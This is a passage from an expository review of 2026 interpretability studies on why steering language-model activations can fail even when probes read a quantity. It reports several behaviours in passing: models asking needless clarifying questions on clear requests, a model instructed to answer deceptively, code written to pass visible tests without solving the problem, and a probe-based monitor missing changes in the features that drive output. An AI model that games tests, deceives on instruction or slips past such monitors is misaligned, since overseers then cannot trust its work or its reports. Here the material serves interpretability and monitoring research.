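When steering doesn't change the output, the researcher may have steered at the wrong layer. In Srivastav's experiment on Qwen, steering from English to Chinese had little effect at layer 12 but worked well at layers 17 to 23. Steering from Chinese to English had no such gap. Steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. A test at one layer could easily have given a false null, so the next step after a null result is to repeat the test across layers.

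Steering at the right layer won't work if it edits the wrong token. Attention may already have copied the quantity to later tokens, and editing the original token then won't change those copies. If a probe can read the quantity at later tokens, that suggests it was copied. The researcher can then steer those tokens as well, or steer the original one at an earlier layer.

### Alignment with the output

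Later layers may not respond to a direction that a probe can read. In an April 2026 study, Billa tried to predict where steering would work from how well the representation aligned with the model's output. Billa measured this alignment by using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation, and counting how often the correct token ranked first.

The reasoning is that steering adds a vector *d* to the activation. If later layers mostly pass *d* along, the final step converts it into changes in the token scores:

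change in scores ≈ *C*(*d*)

where *C* is the final output step. Steering should work if these changes favour the target token. If they favour unrelated tokens, the direction may separate the two groups of activations perfectly and still fail.

Billa tested 24 yes-or-no concepts in five models, steering with a difference of means. The rank correlation between a concept's best logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. By contrast, a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. When Billa tried to make the same model answer "Paris" instead of "London", steering worked at layer 22 but not at layer 13, the middle layer, which researchers often choose by default.

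Part of the high correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. For gender, one of the exceptions, the accuracy was 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the probability had little room to rise, but it started at about 0.4, so this can't be the whole explanation.

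A model may use a quantity that aligns poorly with the output, because later layers may transform it before it affects any token, as they presumably do with the character count in Gurnee and colleagues' line-breaking experiment. Srivastav's success at layers 5 to 7 also shows that steering in early layers can work. Low alignment is therefore a reason to expect a null result from simple steering toward a particular token, which makes that result weak evidence that the model doesn't use the quantity.

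For entropy, the researcher can replace the logit lens with a gradient. If *H* is the output entropy and *δ* is the steering vector, then for a small push

change in entropy ≈ ∇*H* · *δ*

where ∇*H* is the gradient of the output entropy with respect to the activation. A value near 0 means that small pushes along *δ* won't work at that site, though larger ones might.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use a similar gradient to choose the edit itself. They argue that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match the way the model uses number. Their method changes the activation in whichever direction most increases the score of the target verb relative to the original verb. Although this is a good way to change the verb, it is a poor test of whether the model uses number, because the researcher has chosen the direction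 for its effect on the output.

### Codes that one direction misses

A model may represent the same quantity differently in different contexts. Suppose one coordinate equals *q* in half the contexts and −*q* in the other half. Its average is 0 for every value of *q*, so the centroids are identical and the steering vector is 0. If the split is uneven, say 60% to 40%, the vector points the wrong way in the smaller group of contexts.

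If this is the problem, slopes will differ sharply between kinds of text. The researcher can compute centroids separately for each kind, then steer each kind with its own vector and with the others. G. and Lindsey's centroids for text the model wrote and text from elsewhere are an obvious case to test. Vectors that point in different directions can still steer about equally well, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found when it compared vectors from seven kinds of prompt.

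The model may also encode the quantity nonlinearly, so that no single direction captures it. In BERT's first nine layers, Canby and colleagues' nonlinear edits were more reliable than their linear ones, while a linear edit was best in the last three. A null result from linear steering is therefore weaker evidence in early layers that the model doesn't use the quantity, at least for this property and model.

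When a nonlinear probe far outperforms a linear one, the gap is a warning sign, but it can mislead. On Billa's geography questions, a nonlinear probe scored 100%, compared with 28% for the logit lens. The probe had probably learned part of the task, because Gemma-2-2B answered only 60% of these questions correctly. Billa instead infers that the answers are present in a nonlinear form.

Replacing the whole activation is a better next step, because it doesn't require knowing how the activation encodes the quantity. If the replacement changes the output and the centroid shift doesn't, the shift has missed something that affects the output. That something might still be a different quantity, so the researcher should choose pairs of texts that differ in as little else as possible.

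### Copies and compensation

Editing one representation of a quantity may have no effect because the model contains another copy of the same quantity. After steering, the researcher can check for these copies by applying readouts to other tokens and to the part of the activation that the edit did not change. If these readouts still give the old value, the next step is to edit all the copies together.

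Ablation is especially prone to this problem. Canby and colleagues' two removal methods had completeness scores of about 0.3, which means that the checking probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83 on average. Complete removal would have left it at 0.5. After such incomplete removal, an unchanged output would be little evidence about whether BERT uses the property. Canby and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low scores. No real sentence has a subject without a number, so the probe wasn't trained on activations like these and its predictions may be unreliable.

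Later parts of the model can also compensate for an edit, which researchers call self-repair. In a 2023 experiment cited by Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found that normally inactive backup components can take over when an experimenter disables an earlier one. Suppose steering reduces one component's contribution to the output by 1, and a later component increases its own by 0.8 in response. The output falls by only 0.2, even though the model depends heavily on the first component.

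To detect this, the researcher can record what each later component adds to the residual stream with and without steering, and look for changes that oppose the edit. The researcher can then repeat the steering with the opposing components frozen at their unsteered values. In the example, the output would fall by the full 1. Freezing every later component would be a mistake, because some may carry the quantity to the output.

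### Thresholds and too few contexts

Steering may also fail because the push is too weak to reach a threshold. The output then stays flat until the push passes the threshold, where it changes abruptly. The researcher can try stronger pushes within the natural range, or choose contexts where two answers are almost tied and a small push should be enough.

Recording only the model's answer adds another threshold, because an effect can be too small to change the answer. In the MLP experiment by Makelov and colleagues, the preference for the right name fell by 46.7%, but only 4.2% of answers changed, so counting answers would have shown almost no effect. Measuring probabilities or logits avoids this problem. If a straight path leaves the curve of natural activations before it reaches the threshold, the researcher can steer along the curve instead.

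A steering vector computed from too few examples may be poor. In two of Billa's five main groups of questions, the average for the target answer came from only 3 or 4 prompts. A simple way to check the vector is to split the data randomly in half and recompute it from each half. If the two versions point in very different directions, the researcher needs more data for steering to be a useful test.

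With too few test contexts, the slope is uncertain even when the vector is good. In the earlier example, eight contexts left a margin of about ±0.18, so an estimate of 0 would be compatible with a true slope of 0.15. Narrowing the margin to ±0.1 would take about 20 contexts, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 70.

### What a credible null needs

A null result is credible only if the experiment could have detected an effect. A positive control can show this. It is an edit that should change the output, made at the same layers and tokens, on the same contexts, and with the same measurement. For entropy, one option is to push the activations along the gradient of output entropy. If that also does nothing, the problem may be the code or the choice of layers and tokens.

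The control's effect should also be about as small as the smallest effect worth detecting. A control that changes entropy by 2 nats doesn't show that the experiment could detect a change of 0.05 nats. The researcher can reduce the push until the control's effect is that small, then check that the analysis still finds it. A gradient control only tests whether the steering and measurement work, so a second control is worth adding that steers a quantity the model is already known to use. In the entropy test, steering surprise could be this second control if it were done at the same layers.

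A credible null result also needs a sweep of layers, tokens and strengths, with a readout to confirm that each edit changed the represented quantity by the intended amount. Sweeping 80 layers at five strengths gives 400 tests, and about 20 would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so any site that seems to work needs to be confirmed on new contexts. A larger sweep also makes it harder to establish that no site works, because the claim has to hold at every site.

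A site passes only if its whole interval lies within the range the researcher chose in advance as too small to matter. The interval should be for the gain, not the raw slope, because at a steering fraction of 0.5, a slope of 0.08 is a gain of 0.16.

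## Quantities that could be read but did not control the output

A flat response slope, like the one for output entropy, is only one way that the results of reading a quantity and controlling it can differ. Studies of other quantities in 2026 produced three kinds of result. In some, steering failed to change the output as expected. In one, removing a probe's direction changed the output, but the features closest to that direction had little effect. In another, steering worked well even though the model's ordinary replies reflected the quantity only partly. Several of these studies also include a direction that passed, which makes the failures easier to judge.

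### Settled gains and losses

People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have realised, for example by selling the shares. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between paper and realised outcomes and whether its bets depend on it. Using 756 pairs of prompts, they subtracted the average layer-18 activation for paper gains and losses from the average for realised ones. The readout along the resulting direction was higher for the realised version in 91% of 756 new pairs and in 81% of the 324 pairs they used for steering.

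They then steered the last token on those 648 prompts, which asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at all five strengths. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered. At equal and opposite strengths, the part of the change that depended on the steering direction was about −2 francs, and the part that did not was about 10 francs.

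The push was probably large enough. The average readout differed by 137 between the two versions of the steering prompts, and the steering strengths went up to 150. If both figures are measured along the same unit-length direction, the strongest push slightly exceeded that difference.

Other parts of the test are weaker. Walsh and Barkett steered only one layer. Many individual answers could have changed even though the median change was zero, and the averages have no confidence intervals. At a strength of −50, about a third of the replies (222 of 648) broke the required format of exactly two numbers. Walsh and Barkett argue that even weak steering would have had opposite effects when its direction was reversed. But without confidence intervals, it is hard to know whether the test could have detected such effects if they were small.

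As a positive control, they asked Gemma to label each situation as realised or not. Steering toward "realised" raised the share of "realised" labels from 0.140 to 0.198, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.120. Both changes have the right sign but are small. The control also used a slightly different direction, computed from all the prompts, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. Across all runs, steered and unsteered, Gemma labelled only 17% of the settled cases correctly, so the direction may represent something looser than realised status, such as whether a situation sounds finished.

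Steering may also have had little effect to reproduce. In Gemma's unsteered answers, wagers were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the readout, but this difference fell to 5 francs (p = 0.78) after Walsh and Barkett controlled for prompt features such as topic and the size of the gain or loss. If Gemma's bets hardly depend on realised status, a flat response to steering is unsurprising. The null result makes a large effect at layer 18 and the last token unlikely, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

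### Questions about requests that are already clear

Zavattari and colleagues have better evidence that a readable quantity did not control the output. In their agent task, four of the five model families asked a clarifying question on 84% to 90% of requests that were already clear. Misreading clear requests as ambiguous does not seem to explain this, because the ambiguity readout in those four families was similar whether the model asked or acted. In Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged −2.22 when the model asked needlessly and −2.65 when it acted, where negative values mean "clear".

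They then changed this readout at the last token before the reply in Qwen and Gemma. Shifting it further toward "clear" stopped at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. This is weaker evidence against causal use than it seems, because the readout was already on the "clear" side, so even a model that used it might not have changed its decision.

Making clear requests look ambiguous is a more informative test, but the samples were very small. The edit produced a question in 0 of 13 cases in Qwen and 1 of 12 in Gemma, and the upper limits of the 95% intervals were 23% and 35%.

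Even so, the Qwen result is evidence that the model does not rely fully on this representation. In a later experiment, unsteered Qwen asked a question on about 84% of clear requests and 93% of ambiguous ones, so real ambiguity turned at least 9 of every 16 direct actions (56%) into questions. If Qwen's decision depended fully on this representation, the edit should have had a similar effect, but the interval for the edit's effect stops at 23%. Information about ambiguity therefore probably reaches the decision through other tokens, layers or directions.

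The experiment also has a good positive control. Changing the activation at the same token along the direction that predicts whether the model will ask turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions across the five families. These rates required pushing the readout well beyond its typical value for acting. Setting it to that typical value flipped only 12% to 20% of the questions in four families, and 75% in the fifth, Phi-4. Random directions flipped none at these sites, but Zavattari and colleagues tried them only at this milder setting.

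Phi-4 may work differently. It asked needlessly only 36% of the time, and when it did, its ambiguity readout was much closer to "ambiguous" (−12, compared with −41 when it acted). This is consistent with Phi-4 using the quantity, but the two-way steering test covered only Qwen and Gemma.

### Reasoning that is on track

Correctness is an odd quantity to steer, because a model can't solve a problem just by representing its answer as right. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle in which the player combines up to six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step and can return to an earlier state after a dead end. It solved 71% of test puzzles.

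A probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with a score that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution, where 0.5 is guessing. Nwadike and colleagues steered along probe weights, differences of means, and vectors optimised to make a correct answer more likely, but none of these helped consistently. When they steered attention heads on 256 puzzles, the best difference-of-means vectors corrected 5 wrong answers and made 4 right ones wrong. The best optimised vectors corrected 5 and broke 3, and probe weights applied to all the heads corrected 3 and broke 7.

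The first of these results is a net gain of 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of about ±2.3, so a large improvement in that setting is unlikely. The results in the other settings also suggest no large improvement, and steering more often mainly made more answers wrong. Together, these results are strong evidence that adding a fixed vector at these sites doesn't make this model reason better.

This is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use its representation of correctness. If the model used that representation, it would probably affect when the model turns back. The natural test is to steer toward "dead end" and count how often the model returns to an earlier state. Steering changed how often the model turned back and how long its solutions were, but the changes varied with the method and site.

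The optimised vectors also serve as a positive control, and they failed too. This suggests that the problem is the type of intervention rather than the correctness directions. One fixed vector may be unable to help because the right next step differs from puzzle to puzzle.

### Events later in a story

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering method to two models, and only one passed the test. They had four models write 500 stories each and labelled the main events by whether they changed a character's mind, the relations between characters, or the outside world. In all four models, probes at the end of one event predicted the type of the next better than classifiers that used embeddings of the text so far.

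They then steered two of the models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, toward or away from social events. They added the probe's direction at every generated token, measuring strength in standard deviations of the readout. The table shows results from a pilot with 30 stories per condition. In each cell, the first figure is for steering toward social events and the second is for steering away.

| Strength | OLMo: change in share of social events (points) | Gemma: change in share of social events (points) | Gemma stories that fell apart |
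|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5 / −0.9 | +2.8 / −0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | +12.3 / −4.8 | +0.5 / +1.6 | 0 / 0 |
| 8 | +8.2 / −9.4 | −11.7 / −13.9 | 22 / 29 |
| 16 | +12.8 / −26.3 | −23.7 / −23.7 | 30 / 30 |

OLMo passed the steering test. In a larger run with 100 stories per condition, steering at a strength of 32 raised the share of social events by 26 percentage points one way and lowered it by 33 the other way. That strength is far outside the natural range, so the result shows that the direction can control the story, but not that OLMo normally uses it to choose events.

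Gemma's null result is weak evidence. Its stories barely changed at steering strengths up to 4, but OLMo's response at those strengths was also unreliable. By strength 16, where OLMo responded clearly, every steered Gemma story had become incoherent, so the two models can't be compared at that strength.

Steering along the Gemma direction did damage that random pushes of the same length did not, so the direction does affect the model, but not in the intended way. One possible reason is that Jung and colleagues steered along probe weights. The readout's standard deviation was 0.045 in Gemma, compared with 1.69 in OLMo. This gap may reflect a difference in activation scale, but it could also mean that the Gemma probe relies on a direction along which activations hardly vary, as a decoder can when it subtracts noise. Steering with a difference of means would test this explanation.

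### What a failed steer leaves open

A test can give a precise null result and still have little power to detect an effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a model along a direction from which a linear readout could identify the truth perfectly. In one type of trial, the model never answered truthfully without steering, and it still never did in 1,000 trials at each of several small doses. This puts the upper limit of the effect at 0.3 percentage points. But the rate started at zero, so it couldn't fall, and it could rise only if steering pushed an answer across the threshold.

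Small samples can also hide an effect. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested whether models use information about correctness that different models represent in similar ways. Only 5 of 800 problems met the original criterion for the ablation test, and the results on those 5 showed no sign that the information affected the answers. A looser criterion admitted 224 problems, and removing the information then flipped 5.5% of answers on average across eight models.

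Steering and removal can also give different results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that steering failed to correct a language model's medical errors, but erasing the same information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points (p = 0.01). The proposed explanation is that 88% of the signal in the steering direction overlaps with what the model needs for the task. If so, the model may depend on the direction even though steering along it does more harm than good. The overlap also makes the erasure result ambiguous, because removing the shared part, rather than the quantity itself, could have lowered accuracy.

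When a quantity can be read but does not control the output, a probe may still predict behaviour on ordinary inputs, but changing the quantity may not improve that behaviour. Qwen would probably still ask needless questions with a better ambiguity detector, because the readout was already mostly correct.

A researcher can find where the effect of steering stops by measuring the layers between the steered layer and the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends linking information found in one part of a model to later states as well as to behaviour. If steering changes a later state as expected but not the output, the effect is lost after that state.

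### When only part of the direction matters

Tiwari and colleagues took a direction that affected the output and tested which of its parts were responsible. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activation flipped 18.1% of the model's answers.

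To divide the direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ is how active it is. If the probe's weights are *w*, its score is then approximately

*w*·*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ)

They ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of *w*·*d*ᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the feature. Only 2 features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

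To compare the effects, they took larger sets from each ranking and removed equal numbers of features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features. The table gives averages over five repeats. The readout shift is the change in the probe's score relative to its usual size.

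| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Readout shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The formula for the probe's score helps explain the top row. A feature can line up closely with the probe and still contribute nothing if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues took both *f*ᵢ and *w*·*d*ᵢ into account, 16 features had almost the same effect as the whole direction. The probe therefore contains the information needed to find the features that matter, but its weights alone aren't enough to identify them.

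The comparison between shared and probe-only features is less decisive, because the gradient ranking favored the shared features by selecting for effect on the output. This advantage can't fully explain the gap, since the highest-gradient features flipped only 5.4% of answers. But when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features.

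In a run on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The features seem to push the model toward saying "True", so removing them didn't make it more honest.

This method works only if the autoencoder captures the signal the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues also tried it on a probe for reward hacking, here meaning code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing the features most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstructed activations, but almost none on the real ones. An ablation for this probe would therefore have tested only a small part of the signal.

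Zavattari and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and control in Gemma's decision to ask a question or act. Ten autoencoder features predicted the decision almost perfectly, but setting them to values typical of acting made Gemma act in 7 of 78 cases where it had asked a needless question. Another set of features was linked to the decision but not to a general style of asking questions. Changing those features did not switch any decisions from asking to acting, though the experiment covered only one layer and the weaker intervention strength.

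When only part of a direction drives the output, a probe's score can change without a change in behaviour. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the shared features barely moved the score but flipped twice as many answers as removing the features most aligned with the probe. Someone monitoring a model with this probe could miss a change in the features that drive the output, or raise an alarm over a change in features that don't.

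### A lever the model underuses

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some wanted recognition and others wanted criticism. The messages came in pairs that ended with identical words, and only an earlier phrase revealed the intent. In all six models tested, a probe identified the intent with 100% accuracy on new phrasings, while a classifier based on the words alone was near chance.

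A reply counted as honouring a wish for recognition if it offered no unrequested feedback. The table gives the share of replies that met this criterion, with and without steering toward recognition.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

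Steering clearly worked in the first three models. The other three already followed the intent most of the time, which left little room for improvement. For most of the models, Kwon used the same messages to choose the layer and strength and to measure the effect, but for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama the effect also held on objects not used for that choice.

In Qwen2.5-3B, steering failed at layer 24, where the probe first reached 100% accuracy, but worked at layer 28. Steering with a difference of means at layer 24 also failed.

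The ordinary replies of the two smaller Qwen models depend on the intent, though less than they could. These models offered feedback in 77% and 80% of replies to people who wanted criticism, compared with 35% and 40% of replies to people who wanted recognition. Kwon's description of the intent as "discarded" in the models with a gap is therefore too strong. An explicit instruction to respect the intent raised the rate in Qwen2.5-3B from 65% to 93% without steering, so ordinary inputs can produce nearly the same improvement as steering.

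It is less certain that steering works by changing the represented intent. The steering vector that raised the rate to 98% was as long as the average activation at that layer, and one half as long raised it to 82%. Kwon compared the intent direction with 48 random directions of the same length on 24 messages. For each direction, Kwon counted the replies with feedback when steering one way and subtracted the count when steering the other way. The intent direction scored 14 in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, in each case one more than the best random direction.

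Steering toward recognition also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. The share of replies to these requests that contained feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other, but only from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon argues that the direction isn't just a control for feedback, because it is nearly perpendicular to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But two nearly perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output, so the angle is not enough to show this.

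Another of Kwon's contrasts, between people who wanted support with a problem and people who wanted a solution, did not pass the steering test. Probes identified what the person wanted with 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 57% for a classifier based on words. Steering scored 6 and 11 in the two models reported, but random directions scored as high as 19 and 16. The result is inconclusive because steering in random directions changed the replies so much that it could have hidden a real effect.

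As in the main contrast, editing the error signal in the structural-priming vectors changed the output, although the unedited signal didn't have its expected effect. When steering works but ordinary behaviour reflects a quantity only weakly, a probe for that quantity is better evidence of what the model could do than of what it will do. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identifies a wish for criticism perfectly, but predicting that the model will give feedback when and only when the probe detects that wish would be right only a little over 70% of the time.
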